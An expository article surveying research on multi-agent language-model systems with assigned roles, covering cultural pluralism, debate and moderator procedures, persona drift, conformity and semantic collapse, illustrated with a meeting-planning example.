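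The researchers compared the system with the larger model alone, with the same model told in general terms to be pluralistic, and with a version that sent each question to the one community model that seemed to suit it. The table gives their results for ChatGPT. In the first test, the model had to say whether a named value supports an action, opposes it, or could do either. The second measured how often the model chose a given US group's most common survey answer. The third measured how far its answer probabilities were from national survey results, on a scale where 0 means identical.

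| Test | ChatGPT alone | With a general instruction | With one community model | With all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by a named value (% correct) | 60.0 | 65.9 | 45.5 | 73.0 |
| Matching a US group's answer (% correct) | 53.1 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| Distance from national surveys (lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.316 |

The general instruction helped on two tests and hurt on the third. When the task was to cover many values in a written answer, it often led to stiff text that presented one side, then the other, then a conclusion.

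This is limited evidence against prompting. The quoted instruction, "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives", was given to one model, and it offers little guidance when the task is to follow a single value or group. The experiment shows that asking one model to be diverse does not replace six trained models. It did not test six copies of ChatGPT, each given the profile of one community, which is the comparison that matters for systems built on system messages.

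Trained community models also don't guarantee that the final answer includes what they wrote, so a plan could omit a department's main concern even if the department's agent is excellent. In the summaries, an automatic check found that only 51.2% of the community models' comments were reflected anywhere in the final text. About a third of the sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. With ChatGPT as the larger model, the answers covered 29% of the values that the test data listed for each situation. Adding models trained on cultural texts from different continents to the pool raised this to 38%.

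The main practical advantage is that a designer can add a missing group without retraining everything else. Adding one model trained on texts about Asian cultures reduced the distance from survey results in Japan and India by 5.2%, and adding an African model reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Neither addition disturbed the results for other countries.

### Debating cultural norms

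Fu and colleagues later applied these ideas to scoring answers instead of writing them, using five-role checklists. Other later experiments have tested cultural knowledge, the wording of role prompts and panels of agents from different countries.

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. For each story, a model had to say whether a character's behaviour followed the local norm, broke it or did neither. The researchers paired seven small open-weight models in all 21 possible ways. In a debate, both models answered, commented on each other's answer and answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, read the debate and decided.

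Ki and colleagues compared debate against a single answer, a model that reflected on its own answer, and a version in which each model chose whether to reflect or debate. Unless otherwise marked in the table, the models also received a one-sentence statement of the relevant norm. Evenness is a cultural group's accuracy divided by the accuracy for English-speaking countries, averaged over eight groups, so 1 means equal treatment.

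| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| One small model, without the norm | 48.6 | 0.905 |
| One small model | 66.9 | 0.960 |
| One small model that reflects | 68.9 | 0.969 |
| Debate | 76.3 | 0.972 |
| Choice of reflection or debate | 75.6 | 0.958 |
| The larger judge model alone | 79.2 | 0.964 |

Debate helped the small models. Both models in a pair were right on 29.5% of stories before debating and on 63.7% afterward. In the best pair, the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 rose from 68.9% on its own to 79.6% after debate, before the judge's decision.

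But on average the whole system was three points less accurate than the judge answering alone. Anyone who can run the judge would usually do better to ask it directly, unless a small gain in evenness matters more to them. The written norm raised accuracy by about 18 points and evenness by 0.055, more than the debate, which added another 9 points and 0.012. For the meeting, this suggests asking human resources for its actual travel policy before building an agent to debate it.

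The debating models were not assigned cultures to represent. They differed in their training data, and Ki and colleagues leave assigned cultural roles to future work. Their result is evidence for using different base models, whose gaps in knowledge may not overlap. It can't be assumed to hold for copies of one model that differ only in their system messages. The test also treats each country as having one correct norm and includes only 30 to 40 stories for each.

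### Wording a role so that it holds

A role also has to last through a discussion, and designers would like to know which parts of the prompt achieve this. Bo, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*, divide the prompt into five parts:

- the task and persona
- the recent conversation
- passages from the agent's own documents
- optional rules for structuring a reply
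- weights that set how strongly the agent should rely on persona, conversation and documents

A program turns each weight into a plain instruction. If the persona weight is high, the agent must state its role and position before arguing, and if it is low, the agent keeps the persona in the background. During the discussion, the program shifts weight from the documents to the conversation and leaves the persona weight unchanged.

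In one scenario, three agents, each running on a different small model, discussed land use for ten rounds as a farmer, a conservationist and a community representative. Bo and colleagues used embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning) to measure stance as the similarity between an agent's replies and its persona description. On the first land-use question, the similarity was 0.52 without reply rules, 0.51 with light rules and 0.49 with a detailed structure. On the first question in a second scenario, about education, it was 0.52 in all three cases. The rules had a much larger effect on the use of evidence. On the first land-use question, the share of replies that drew on the agent's documents rose from 10% without rules to 32% with light rules.

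Bo and colleagues conclude that prompt design can influence rebuttals, use of evidence and stance. On these two questions, however, the reply rules changed how agents argued but barely changed how closely they resembled their personas. The resemblance measure also has a weakness, since similar wording doesn't mean the same position. If the farmer said that, as a farmer, it now wanted the fields turned into forest, its reply would still resemble its persona. To detect agents that abandon their group's view, researchers need to score the agents' positions.

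### Agents from different countries

*CURIOUSTOGETHER* (Borah, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest form of cultural role. Each of three agents on the same base model was told "Assume you are from [country]", with the countries on different continents. The experiments covered six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and eight tasks, including stories, common-sense questions and moral judgements. In some runs, one or all of the agents were also told to be curious and ask the others questions.

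Giving agents nationalities made their stories more novel, with a score of 0.647 against 0.588 without them, but most of the other effects of nationality were too small to distinguish from chance. Asking questions had more effect. In a task where agents divided jobs among men and women, the rate at which the division followed gender stereotypes fell from about 40% to 25% when agents asked questions, while nationality had no reliable effect.

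When Borah and colleagues added a third round of discussion, stories became less novel, accuracy on the reasoning tasks fell, and stereotyped job assignments became more common. They suggest that the agents may converge as the discussion continues. If so, a panel assembled for its different views gradually loses those differences, and a short exchange is safer.

### The stereotype objection

A model told to represent the sales staff or the people of Brazil may produce no more than a stereotype of them, because it builds the character from whatever its training data associates with the label.

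The transcripts in Borah and colleagues' study give this objection some support. When agents wrote stories together, the Australian agent asked about a kangaroo spirit, the Indian agent about rangoli designs and the Argentine agent about a condor feather. In the job-assignment task, Brazilian agents mentioned their background more than any others and often brought up coffee. One was especially interested in who would prepare the coffee because of its "Brazilian background with coffee culture". These details may explain part of the gain in novelty, since the score measures how far a story is from a reference story. A condor feather increases that distance whether or not an Argentine writer would use one. Borah and colleagues say that their agents do not represent real people from these countries and serve only to add variety.

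Richer profiles reduce the problem somewhat. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that profiles with a full set of survey answers gave more varied replies than "You are a liberal" in 95% of comparisons with GPT-4o and in all comparisons with Claude Sonnet. They admit that this is almost true by definition, and varied replies can still be wrong. They describe earlier research on accuracy as divided. Some studies found that simulated people answered much like the real survey participants they were based on, while others found that simulated people failed to reproduce human behaviour, and nobody has worked out when to expect each result.

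Common tests can also reward stereotyping. *Modular Pluralism* counts an answer as correct if it matches a group's most common answer. A system that gave that answer for every member of the group would get a perfect score, even though it would misrepresent everyone who disagreed.

Ashkinaze and colleagues reply that a panel would have to be very accurate to replace people, but can be useful with less accuracy if its purpose is to help people think. They also argue that designers should compare an imperfect representation with the alternative, which may be that nobody considers the perspective. They expect human focus groups to be better when there is enough money and participants can be recruited.

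This reply is convincing when the panel is used to find objections. If a simulated salesperson complains that lunch is too short, the organiser can ask a real one, and a false alarm takes only a minute to rule out. An objection that the panel misses is more dangerous, because the organiser may believe that sales has already been consulted. The reply also doesn't justify counting simulated opinions. If seven of ten simulated employees accept the 11:00 start, the organiser still has no reliable estimate of what share of the real staff would, and a vote among such agents is unreliable for the same reason.

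## Exchanging drafts and objections

An agent that speaks for the sales staff can improve the plan only if its objections change the text. The system therefore needs a procedure for exchanging drafts and objections. The main options are a debate, a chain and a moderator, which differ in what each agent reads and when the exchange stops.

### Debate, chain and moderator

In a debate, every agent starts with an answer of its own.

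1. Each agent writes an answer without seeing the others.
2. The program sends every agent the latest answers from all the others.
3. Each agent defends its answer or revises it.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answers agree or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds. If the agents still disagree, a vote or a judge decides.

Agents in a debate usually see each other's messages in full. Of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues analysed, 72% connect every agent to every other, and 86% pass messages on word for word. In 47% of the designs, agents reply at the same time, so none of them gains influence by speaking first. However, simultaneous replies may contain incompatible changes, which a later step has to merge.

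In a chain, the agents work on a single draft.

1. One agent writes the draft.
2. The next agent reads it, revises it for its own constraint or perspective and passes it on.
3. After the last agent, the draft returns to the first.
4. The exchange stops when a full pass leaves the draft unchanged, or after a fixed number of passes.

An agent in a chain may see only the current draft, or also the reasons for earlier changes. A chain needs no merging step, but an early error can spread through every later version. The order of the agents also matters, because early contributions can anchor later ones and no agent corrects the last one's edits. Motger and colleagues found that studies rarely control for speaking order, although a program could easily randomise it.

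With a moderator, the agents comment on a text that none of them wrote.

1. Each agent states its position and its objections.
2. The moderator reads all the statements and writes a joint proposal.
3. Each agent accepts the proposal, rejects it or asks for a change.
4. The moderator revises the proposal and asks again, until every agent accepts or the rounds run out.

A moderator can read the agents' statements so that the agents do not have to read one another's. The moderator then determines which objections stay in the discussion, and a point it overlooks can be lost entirely.

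### Two rounds on the meeting plan

Suppose a chain of four agents, one for each hard constraint, revises a plan for the one-day meeting. The first draft runs from 10:00 to 16:00 and costs €5,900, of which €3,900 is for a hall near the station and €2,000 is for a buffet. The workshop room is up a flight of stairs, and the buffet includes cheese. The end-time agent finds nothing to correct in either round, so it does not appear in the table.

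| Step | Change | Cost | Access | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | | €5,900, met | missed | missed |
| Round 1, access agent | ground-floor workshop room (+€200) | €6,100, missed | met | missed |
| Round 1, menu agent | vegan caterer (+€200) | €6,300, missed | met | met |
| Round 1, cost agent | cheaper vegetarian buffet (−€400) | €5,900, met | met | missed |
| Round 2, access agent | none | €5,900, met | met | missed |
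| Round 2, menu agent | vegan caterer again, with a note giving the reason (+€400) | €6,300, missed | met | met |
| Round 2, cost agent | hall for five hours instead of six (−€300) | €6,000, met | met | met |

The cheese was back in the draft at the end of round 1. The cost agent had received only the draft, which was €300 too expensive, and a cheaper buffet was an easy saving. In round 2, the menu agent's note ruled that saving out, so the cost agent shortened the hire of the hall instead. Without the note, it would probably have chosen the cheaper buffet again, and every later round would have ended with the same unsuitable plan. A program that stops when the draft no longer changes from one round to the next would have accepted that plan, so it should check the constraints before it stops.

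The final plan starts at 11:00, which suits the people who travel in but shortens engineering's workshop by an hour. No agent in this chain represents engineering, so the exchange contains no record of this loss.

A debate among the same agents would have a different problem, which is that no agent would check the merged plan's total before the second round. In the first round, the access agent and the menu agent would each add €200 to the draft while the cost agent approved the original €5,900, so the merged plan would cost €6,300. A moderator that collected the objections first could see the full extra cost and look for savings before proposing anything.

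### How long the discussion should last

Becker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, tested how the form and length of a discussion affect its result. Three copies of Llama-3-70B discussed each task, each playing an expert role that the same model had invented. During the first five rounds, the discussion ended only if all three accepted the current draft. After that, a majority was enough, and after seven rounds the program took the latest draft.

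The table compares four forms of discussion against a single model that reasoned step by step. The strategy questions require several steps of reasoning. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Form | Who reads what | Rounds | Messages | Strategy questions (% correct) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | | | | 56.9 | 36.6 |
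| Memory | Everyone reads everything | 1.75 | 4.79 | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| Relay | Each agent reads only its predecessor's message | 2.61 | 7.00 | 62.9 | 25.2 |
| Report | A central agent reads everything, and the other two exchange messages only with it | 1.77 | 5.23 | 60.9 | 24.9 |
| Debate | One agent writes to the other two, which then argue between themselves | 1.52 | 7.58 | 61.9 | 30.0 |

All four forms beat the single model on the strategy questions but did worse than it at translation. The differences between the forms were mostly small. Restricting what agents could read made the relay about 50% longer than the open discussion without clearly improving accuracy, so there is usually little reason to hide messages. The main exception was a set of ethics questions, on which the report form scored 87.1%, compared with 80.7% for the single model and about 82% to 83% for the other forms. The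 two outer agents in the report form could not influence each other directly, which may have helped.

Most discussions were short, often because the other agents accepted the first draft. Becker could not tell whether the agents were good at compromising or just unlikely to propose something new once a reasonable draft existed. In either case, the agent that writes the first draft has a lot of influence. To reduce this influence, a designer could have every agent write its own answer before reading the others, as in the debate procedure above.

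Long discussions are hard to judge fairly because agents may talk longest about the hardest tasks. Becker therefore grouped the tasks by how many rounds the agents needed and looked at how the single model did on each group.

| Task | System | 1 round | 2–3 rounds | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy questions (% correct) | Single model | 57.8 | 56.9 | 44.6 |
| | Three agents | 62.2 | 62.8 | 69.1 |
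| Ethical questions (% correct) | Single model | 82.9 | 79.1 | 76.5 |
| | Three agents | 93.5 | 86.5 | 47.1 |
| Translation (BLEU) | Single model | 38.1 | 38.1 | 36.6 |
| | Three agents | 34.8 | 23.8 | 21.0 |

The strategy questions that took longest were harder for the single model, and the agents had their largest lead on them. In translation, the sentences in every group were about equally hard for the single model, yet the agents' score fell by almost 14 points. Becker calls this "problem drift". As the agents continue to discuss, they overlook strict requirements, for instance by offering several translations when the task asks for one.

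Problem drift matters for any system that revises a plan many times, but this evidence for it is indirect, because BLEU also lowers the score of a good translation that uses different words from the reference. Scoring each draft against the same list of constraints would show much more clearly whether revision loses requirements. The drop on ethical questions is even less certain, since it comes from a single run on a small test in which few discussions can have lasted that long. The model is also at least two generations behind current ones. Still, Borah and colleagues found that a third round hurt performance on several tasks, so a designer should have a specific reason for letting agents continue past the second.

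The way agents phrase their objections may matter too. In a test on the strategy questions in *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), agents with a neutral prompt answered 58.6% correctly. Agents told to look for weaknesses in the other replies scored 61.4%, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Accuracy fell to 52.2% with a third prompt, which imposed a fixed outline and had agents share their reasoning but not their solutions. Becker and colleagues attribute the drop to the strict format, but withholding the solutions could also explain it, because agents can't correct an answer they never see.

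### A joint proposal and a vote

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) tested the moderator procedure on moral dilemmas. They used the system message to instruct a model to reason in five steps, written as a first-person story. The model identifies who is deciding, lists everyone with a stake in the outcome, follows the consequences of each action at least two steps ahead, states what remains uncertain, and commits to a decision.

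Three agents received this message. One spoke for the person who formally decides, one for the person most affected and one for a third party. The researchers wrote five scenarios with strong conflicts, including one about a whistleblower at a drug company and one about an engineer of autonomous vehicles. They ran 100 debates, half with gpt-5.4-nano and half with GPT-4o, and changed the procedure step by step:

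- **Fixed actions:** The agents debated for three rounds and had to choose from a fixed list of actions. All three agreed in 6% of debates.
- **Open actions:** The agents could propose actions of their own, and a moderator could point out a possible joint solution. Full agreement rose only to 9%. The moderator found a coherent joint solution in 82% of debates, but the agents didn't settle on it by themselves.
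- **Joint text:** The moderator showed its text to the agents, which could accept it, accept it with a modification or reject it. None rejected it, but no debate ended in full agreement because every agent asked for a different change.
- **Revised text and vote:** The moderator wrote a second text that addressed all three requests, and the agents could only accept or reject it. All three accepted in 78 of 82 debates, or 95%. Of the 246 individual votes, 4 were rejections.

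The 95% figure excludes 18 debates that produced no joint text and so never reached the vote. If they count as failures, the procedure reached full agreement in 78% of debates, still a large improvement on 9%.

Cooper and Velásquez interpret the acceptances as a sign that agents revise their positions once a proposal answers their objections. Some details support this interpretation. The second text addressed an average of 2.98 of the three requested changes. All four rejections came from agents for an affected person or a third party, in scenarios where granting one agent's request undermined another's interests. Changing the moderator also made little difference overall. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced gpt-4o-mini as moderator for the gpt-5.4-nano agents, the rate of full agreement was 88%, compared with 90% before. In the autonomous-vehicle scenario, however, it fell from nine debates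 in ten to six in ten.

### Reconciliation or compliance

In the last step, the moderator improved the text, but the ballot also no longer had a middle option. Every agent had chosen that option in the previous round, and none had rejected even the first version. An agent that still had a reservation now had to accept or reject the whole text. With only those two options, perhaps nearly all of the agents would have accepted the first version too.

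The experiment did not include such a vote, so its results can't distinguish the effect of a better proposal from the effect of fewer options on the ballot. Another useful test would be to deliberately ignore one agent's request when revising the text. If that agent still accepted the revision, its vote would reflect compliance.

The votes give some reason to suspect that agents accepted out of compliance. GPT-4o agents accepted in all 42 of their debates, and all four rejections came from gpt-5.4-nano agents. Both models faced the same scenarios, so an agent's willingness to reject seems to depend partly on its base model, not just on what is at stake for the person it represents. Models also often agree too easily in other settings, whatever their role.

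Later tests also produced less agreement. In a first replication on 30 everyday dilemmas, 22 of 60 debates reached agreement before the final vote and 35 of the other 38 did so afterwards. Cooper and Velásquez describe this as 100% combined convergence, which must include three debates without full agreement. In a separate test on 30 held-out dilemmas, 52% of debates ended in full agreement when agents received the story-like message, compared with 63% when they received a plain instruction to think step by step. With 60 debates per condition, that difference could be chance, but the story-like message clearly isn't necessary for agreement. Fewer debates ended with an unresolved rejection under the story-like message (8%) than under the plain instruction (17%).

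In their ethics statement, Cooper and Velásquez write that "procedural multistakeholder convergence is not stakeholder consent" and suggest that a working system should send the remaining rejections to a human. That is sensible, but only 4 of the 246 votes were rejections, so a person who saw nothing else would learn very little. The changes that agents requested one round earlier are more informative, because every agent asked for something. For the meeting, an organiser could take those requests to the actual departments.

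A single model can also list the people a decision affects if its instructions ask for them, so a panel has to contribute more than that list. With an ordinary instruction to think step by step, four models named at most one stakeholder in 15% to 31% of their answers. The five-part message reduced this to 1.2% or less for every model. A plain prompt that asked for every relevant perspective, with a similar token limit, reduced it to between 0% and 3%, though three of the four models named more stakeholders with the five-part message.

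### Agents as projections onto constraints

The experiments so far don't explain why passing a draft between agents should help. *Multi-Agent Constraint Factorization Reveals Latent Invariant Solution Structure* (Scofield, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It is a single-author preprint and contains no experiments with language models.

Scofield treats each possible draft as a point x in a space. The drafts that satisfy agent i's constraints form a set Aᵢ, and the drafts that satisfy everyone form the set A where all these sets overlap. When agent i revises a draft, it moves the point to the nearest point in Aᵢ, which mathematicians call a projection and write as Pᵢ(x). In other words, the agent makes the smallest change that satisfies its own constraints. One round with m agents is then

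xₖ₊₁ = Pₘ(… P₂(P₁(xₖ)) …)

where xₖ is the draft after k rounds. The main theorem makes these assumptions:

- **Convexity:** If two drafts satisfy an agent, so does every point on the straight line between them.
- **Closed sets:** Each set includes its own boundary. "At most €6,000" has this property, while "less than €6,000" doesn't.
- **A common solution:** At least one draft satisfies every agent.
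- **Exact projections:** Every agent always finds the nearest acceptable draft.

Under these conditions, no round moves the draft further from any point in A, because projecting a point onto a convex set never increases its distance from any point in that set, and the points in A belong to all the sets. The theorem adds that the drafts can accumulate only at points in A. In a finite-dimensional space, they therefore converge to a draft that satisfies everyone. John von Neumann proved a version of this result for alternating projections in 1933, and Scofield's contribution is to apply it to agents.

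Suppose one agent requires y = 0 and another requires y = x. The only point that satisfies both is (0, 0). Starting from (4, 0), the second agent moves to the nearest point on its line, (2, 2). The first agent then moves to the nearest point on its own line, (2, 0). The next cycle goes through (1, 1) to (1, 0). The distance to the common point halves with each cycle, and after ten cycles it is about 0.004.

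How quickly this happens depends on the angle θ between the lines, because each cycle multiplies the distance by cos²θ. At 45 degrees the factor is one half, but at 10 degrees it would be 0.97, and the agents would need 23 cycles to halve the distance. Constraints that are nearly incompatible can therefore take many rounds to reconcile, even in ideal conditions. The theorem guarantees only an eventual result, which may take more than two or three rounds.

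If the first agent requires y = 0 and the second requires y = 1, no point satisfies both. Starting from (4, 0), the second agent moves to (4, 1), the first moves back to (4, 0), and they repeat these moves forever. A program that checked the draft only once per cycle would detect no change and might treat the agents as finished. After each move, the draft would satisfy only the constraint of the agent that had just moved. This is the same failure as the returning cheese, except that the meeting did have a solution.

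### What the theory supports

Scofield's worked example has the same gap. Three agents require x = 1, y = 1 and x + y = 1, which is impossible because the first two make the sum 2. Each agent moves only part of the way towards its constraint. Scofield shows that if these moves shrink at a suitable rate, the process approaches the point with the lowest total penalty, (2/3, 2/3), which breaks all three constraints. If the agents made full corrections instead, every cycle would end at (1/2, 1/2), which satisfies only the agent that went last.

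The example is meant to show that several agents can do better than a single agent, which Scofield expects to trade constraints against one another. But (2/3, 2/3) also trades the constraints against one another, and a single agent that minimised the same total penalty would find the same point. Scofield's single agent misses it only because the calculation gives that agent an extra term that pulls its answer towards (0, 0).

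The assumptions also fit text badly. Plans don't form a convex space, since no acceptable plan lies halfway between two venues. Without convexity, agents can get stuck even when a solution exists. For example, the cost agent might accept only the plans at positions 0 and 10 on a line, and the menu agent only those at 1 and 10. Starting from 0, the menu agent moves to 1, the cost agent moves back to 0, and they never reach the plan at 10, which would satisfy both. In the meeting, that plan might be a different venue with its own vegan kitchen, which neither agent would propose as long as a smaller change fixed its own problem.

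Revisions by a language model are also much less controlled than projections. In the example with crossing lines, each agent partly undoes the other's correction, but by a smaller amount every cycle. Nothing ensures that corrections to text shrink in this way. A model that rewrites the whole plan to change the lunch may also drop the accessible room, and some corrections, such as removing cheese from the buffet, are all-or-nothing and can't get gradually smaller. Scofield acknowledges that the guarantees weaken when revisions are noisy or inconsistent, but without measurements nobody can say by how much.

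Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem wouldn't require several agents. Scofield proves that no single agent's projection produces the common set, but only for an agent that enforces just its own constraints. Scofield concedes that one operator projecting directly onto the common set would remove the advantage of several agents, but argues that a real model weighs constraints against one another instead of enforcing each one fully. That may be true of a model that tries to satisfy every constraint in one attempt. However, a single model could also check the constraints one at a time and correct the draft after each check, applying the same projections in the same order and reaching the same result.

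The theory therefore supports checking constraints in sequence, whether one agent does it or several. For the meeting, one agent could check the cost, the access, the menu and the end time in turn, starting again whenever it changes the plan. It should stop when the plan meets every constraint in a full pass, or when it reaches its limit, in which case it should report which constraints the plan still breaks.

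## Whether models keep to their assigned roles

Passing a plan between agents helps only if, in the last round, the access agent is still checking access and the sales agent is still arguing for sales. Agents can stop following their roles for at least three reasons, and each needs its own test.

| Cause | What might happen at the meeting | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The system message loses weight as the conversation grows | After twenty messages, the sales agent comments like a general assistant | Ask probe questions about the role, or rate the agent's replies at intervals |
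| The agent yields to its peers | The sales agent accepts a short lunch because two other agents did | Ask for its private opinion before and after the discussion |
| Agents with the same base model reason alike from the start | Every department's agent picks the same venue before any discussion | Count how the agents' independent choices spread over the options |

Yielding and shared reasoning can both produce artificial consensus, which is agreement that the assigned perspectives don't warrant. The final votes may look the same in both cases, so researchers need to know each agent's position before the discussion to tell the two causes apart.

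### Early evidence from 2024

In 2024, Li and colleagues (not the team behind CAMEL) had copies of LLaMA-2-70B talk to each other, and the copies departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause that Li and colleagues proposed, attention decay, in which the system message has less and less influence on the next reply because it stays the same length while the conversation grows.

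Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, studied what happens when agents disagree. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo agents national personas, put them in groups of five and asked them questions from international opinion surveys. Each agent first answered privately, and the researchers excluded agents whose answers did not fit the survey results for their country. The group then discussed the question, and each agent answered privately again. The table shows how often agents changed their private answer after a debate.

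| Private answers before the debate | Agents | Changed answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All five the same | all | 29.0 |
| Four against one | the lone dissenter | 53.5 |
| | the other four | 46.4 |
| Three against two | the two | 58.9 |
| | the three | 54.4 |
| Five different answers | all | 81.2 |

Lone dissenters and the four agents they faced changed their answers at rates only 7 points apart, which suggests that pressure from the majority was not the main cause. Even when all five agents started with the same answer, 29% gave a different one after the debate. Much of the change therefore seems to be general instability, which could be measured by asking agents the same question twice without a debate. About 16% of the final opinions had not appeared in any agent's first answer or in the debate.

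Agents also showed clearer signs of conformity. Some voiced the group's view during the discussion and returned to their own in private. The agent that opened a debate often changed its position after seeing only the list of participants. Telling agents to stand by their opinions didn't solve the problem. With this instruction, they claimed a nationality other than their own in 3.1% of messages, compared with 0.3% when they were told to collaborate.

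### When the system message goes missing

The program that runs an agent has to send the system message with every request, because the model keeps nothing between requests. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a program that sent the persona of its agent, Paul, only at the start of the session. On later turns, the model, Claude Opus 4.5, received the whole conversation but only the software's general system message. After a series of automatic status checks, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else.

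Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault in a series of tests. None of the 20 sessions with the persona in every request failed, but 37 of the 40 with it only in the first request did. In some of the failures, the agent treated the user's greeting as a message for somebody else. A single status check caused a failure in all ten sessions that had only one, and further checks didn't make failure more likely.

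The conversation could also sustain the persona for a while without the system message. When a friendly exchange with a person replaced the status checks, the model kept the persona on the next turn in all 20 sessions. Putting the persona back in the system message also worked in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it.

Correcting the agent in conversation was less reliable. It restored normal behaviour in 13 of the 37 failed sessions, and even then the persona usually did not return. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 apparently recovered agents answered as Paul, while all 17 agents that had kept their system message did. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring rules for this question after the coders disagreed, but the original rules gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17). The experiments cover one model and one kind of software, so other systems may fail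 less often or in other ways.

Designers can prevent this fault by checking the request log, but they could easily miss it in a transcript. A probe question exposed it here, but probe questions can miss other failures. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models described their persona correctly when asked, while their ordinary replies drifted from it. A good test of role-keeping therefore includes both direct questions and ratings of ordinary replies.

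### Reminders during a conversation

If the system message loses influence over time, repeating it should help. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, four judge models that could not see the persona rated the student's latest replies on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

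Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the symptoms had largely disappeared by the end. The researchers compared three remedies:

- a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona
- the full persona, repeated word for word
- a new instruction from a monitor model, which saw how far each symptom had moved from its level at the first rating

They sent the first two either on a fixed schedule or whenever the total score had moved by more than about 4 points. They sent the monitor's instructions only when the score had moved by that much. The last column shows how much more slowly the score fell once reminders could take effect.

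| Remedy | Timing | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder | fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminding agents only after they drifted had no reliable overall advantage over reminding them on a fixed schedule. It also took more reminders, typically four or five compared with three, because the agents drifted so often. A designer can therefore skip the monitoring and repeat the full persona at regular intervals.

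The 87% is impressive but probably overstates how well the method works. The monitor saw the agent's scores on the same 18 items, from the same judges, that the researchers then used to measure success, so it could coach the agent to score well on those items. A fairer comparison would score the conversations with a different questionnaire. The persona is also unusual because it consists of habits that have to show in how the student talks. An agent that only has to check a €6,000 limit may drift less, and it has little time to drift in a two-round exchange.

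### Models that pull on one another

Other agents' messages also affect how a role develops. *Attractor states* are patterns of behaviour that conversations settle into regardless of their topic. For example, in 2025 Anthropic found that two copies of Claude Opus 4 usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for such patterns in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. The system messages made one agent a supporter and the other an opponent. The agents used the same model in some debates and different models in others. Ko and Geiping compared the replies by their embeddings, which place similar texts close together. When both agents used the same model, their replies ended up in a region typical of that model. These regions also appeared when neither agent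 had a side to defend, so the debating roles did not create them.

Pairs of different models usually moved towards each other. Ko and Geiping measure this as

contraction = 1 − (distance between the two models' final replies) / (distance between the replies each reaches with a copy of itself)

On average over 17 pairs, the two models closed 23.6% of the distance between them. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68.0%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved slightly further apart. Some models shifted toward their partners more than others. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would with its own copy and 1 means it ends where its partner would, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku tends to do.

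To see whether agents also abandoned their assigned positions, Ko and Geiping had them complete a questionnaire about their stance after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were assigned. Some GPT models assigned to oppose even became more supportive. Grok's replies grew more like its partner's, but its position stayed strongly supportive throughout. In the meeting, a designer who gives sales a model that shifts easily and engineering one that rarely shifts may therefore decide the outcome in engineering's favour before the debate starts.

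### Semantic collapse over hundreds of rounds

Conversations between models can also narrow when no model has a position to give up. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for up to 1,000 rounds without a topic, task or role. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote stayed close to where it started. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, varied more in meaning.

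Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention. One was to change the prompt, which they did in six ways:

- a history topic
- distinct personas
- a different open-ended opening
- an explicit instruction to be diverse
- a longer background story
- a structured way of coordinating

None of these reliably widened the range of meaning, and neither did mixing models from different families. Raising Phi-4's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, from 0 to 2 increased its vocabulary about 36-fold but narrowed its range of meaning. Reinforcement learning for diversity made separate conversations differ more, but only because each broke down into its own repetitive nonsense.

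Kong and colleagues suggest that conversations narrow because models repeatedly retrieve and reinforce whatever is already common in the conversation. Conformity doesn't seem to be the main cause. When they reduced one model's tendency to agree with others by 58%, its conversations narrowed just as before. Narrowing also occurred when a single model kept responding to its own text.

This is limited evidence about role loss because the main measure compares the average meaning of all the agents' text in one stretch with the average in the first ten rounds. Three agents that kept their roles perfectly, defending opposed positions for 200 rounds, would still score as narrow. Most conditions also had only three runs per model, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The results do suggest that long discussion is not a reliable way for a panel to produce new ideas, and that new information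 from outside may be more useful than another round.

### One model in several roles

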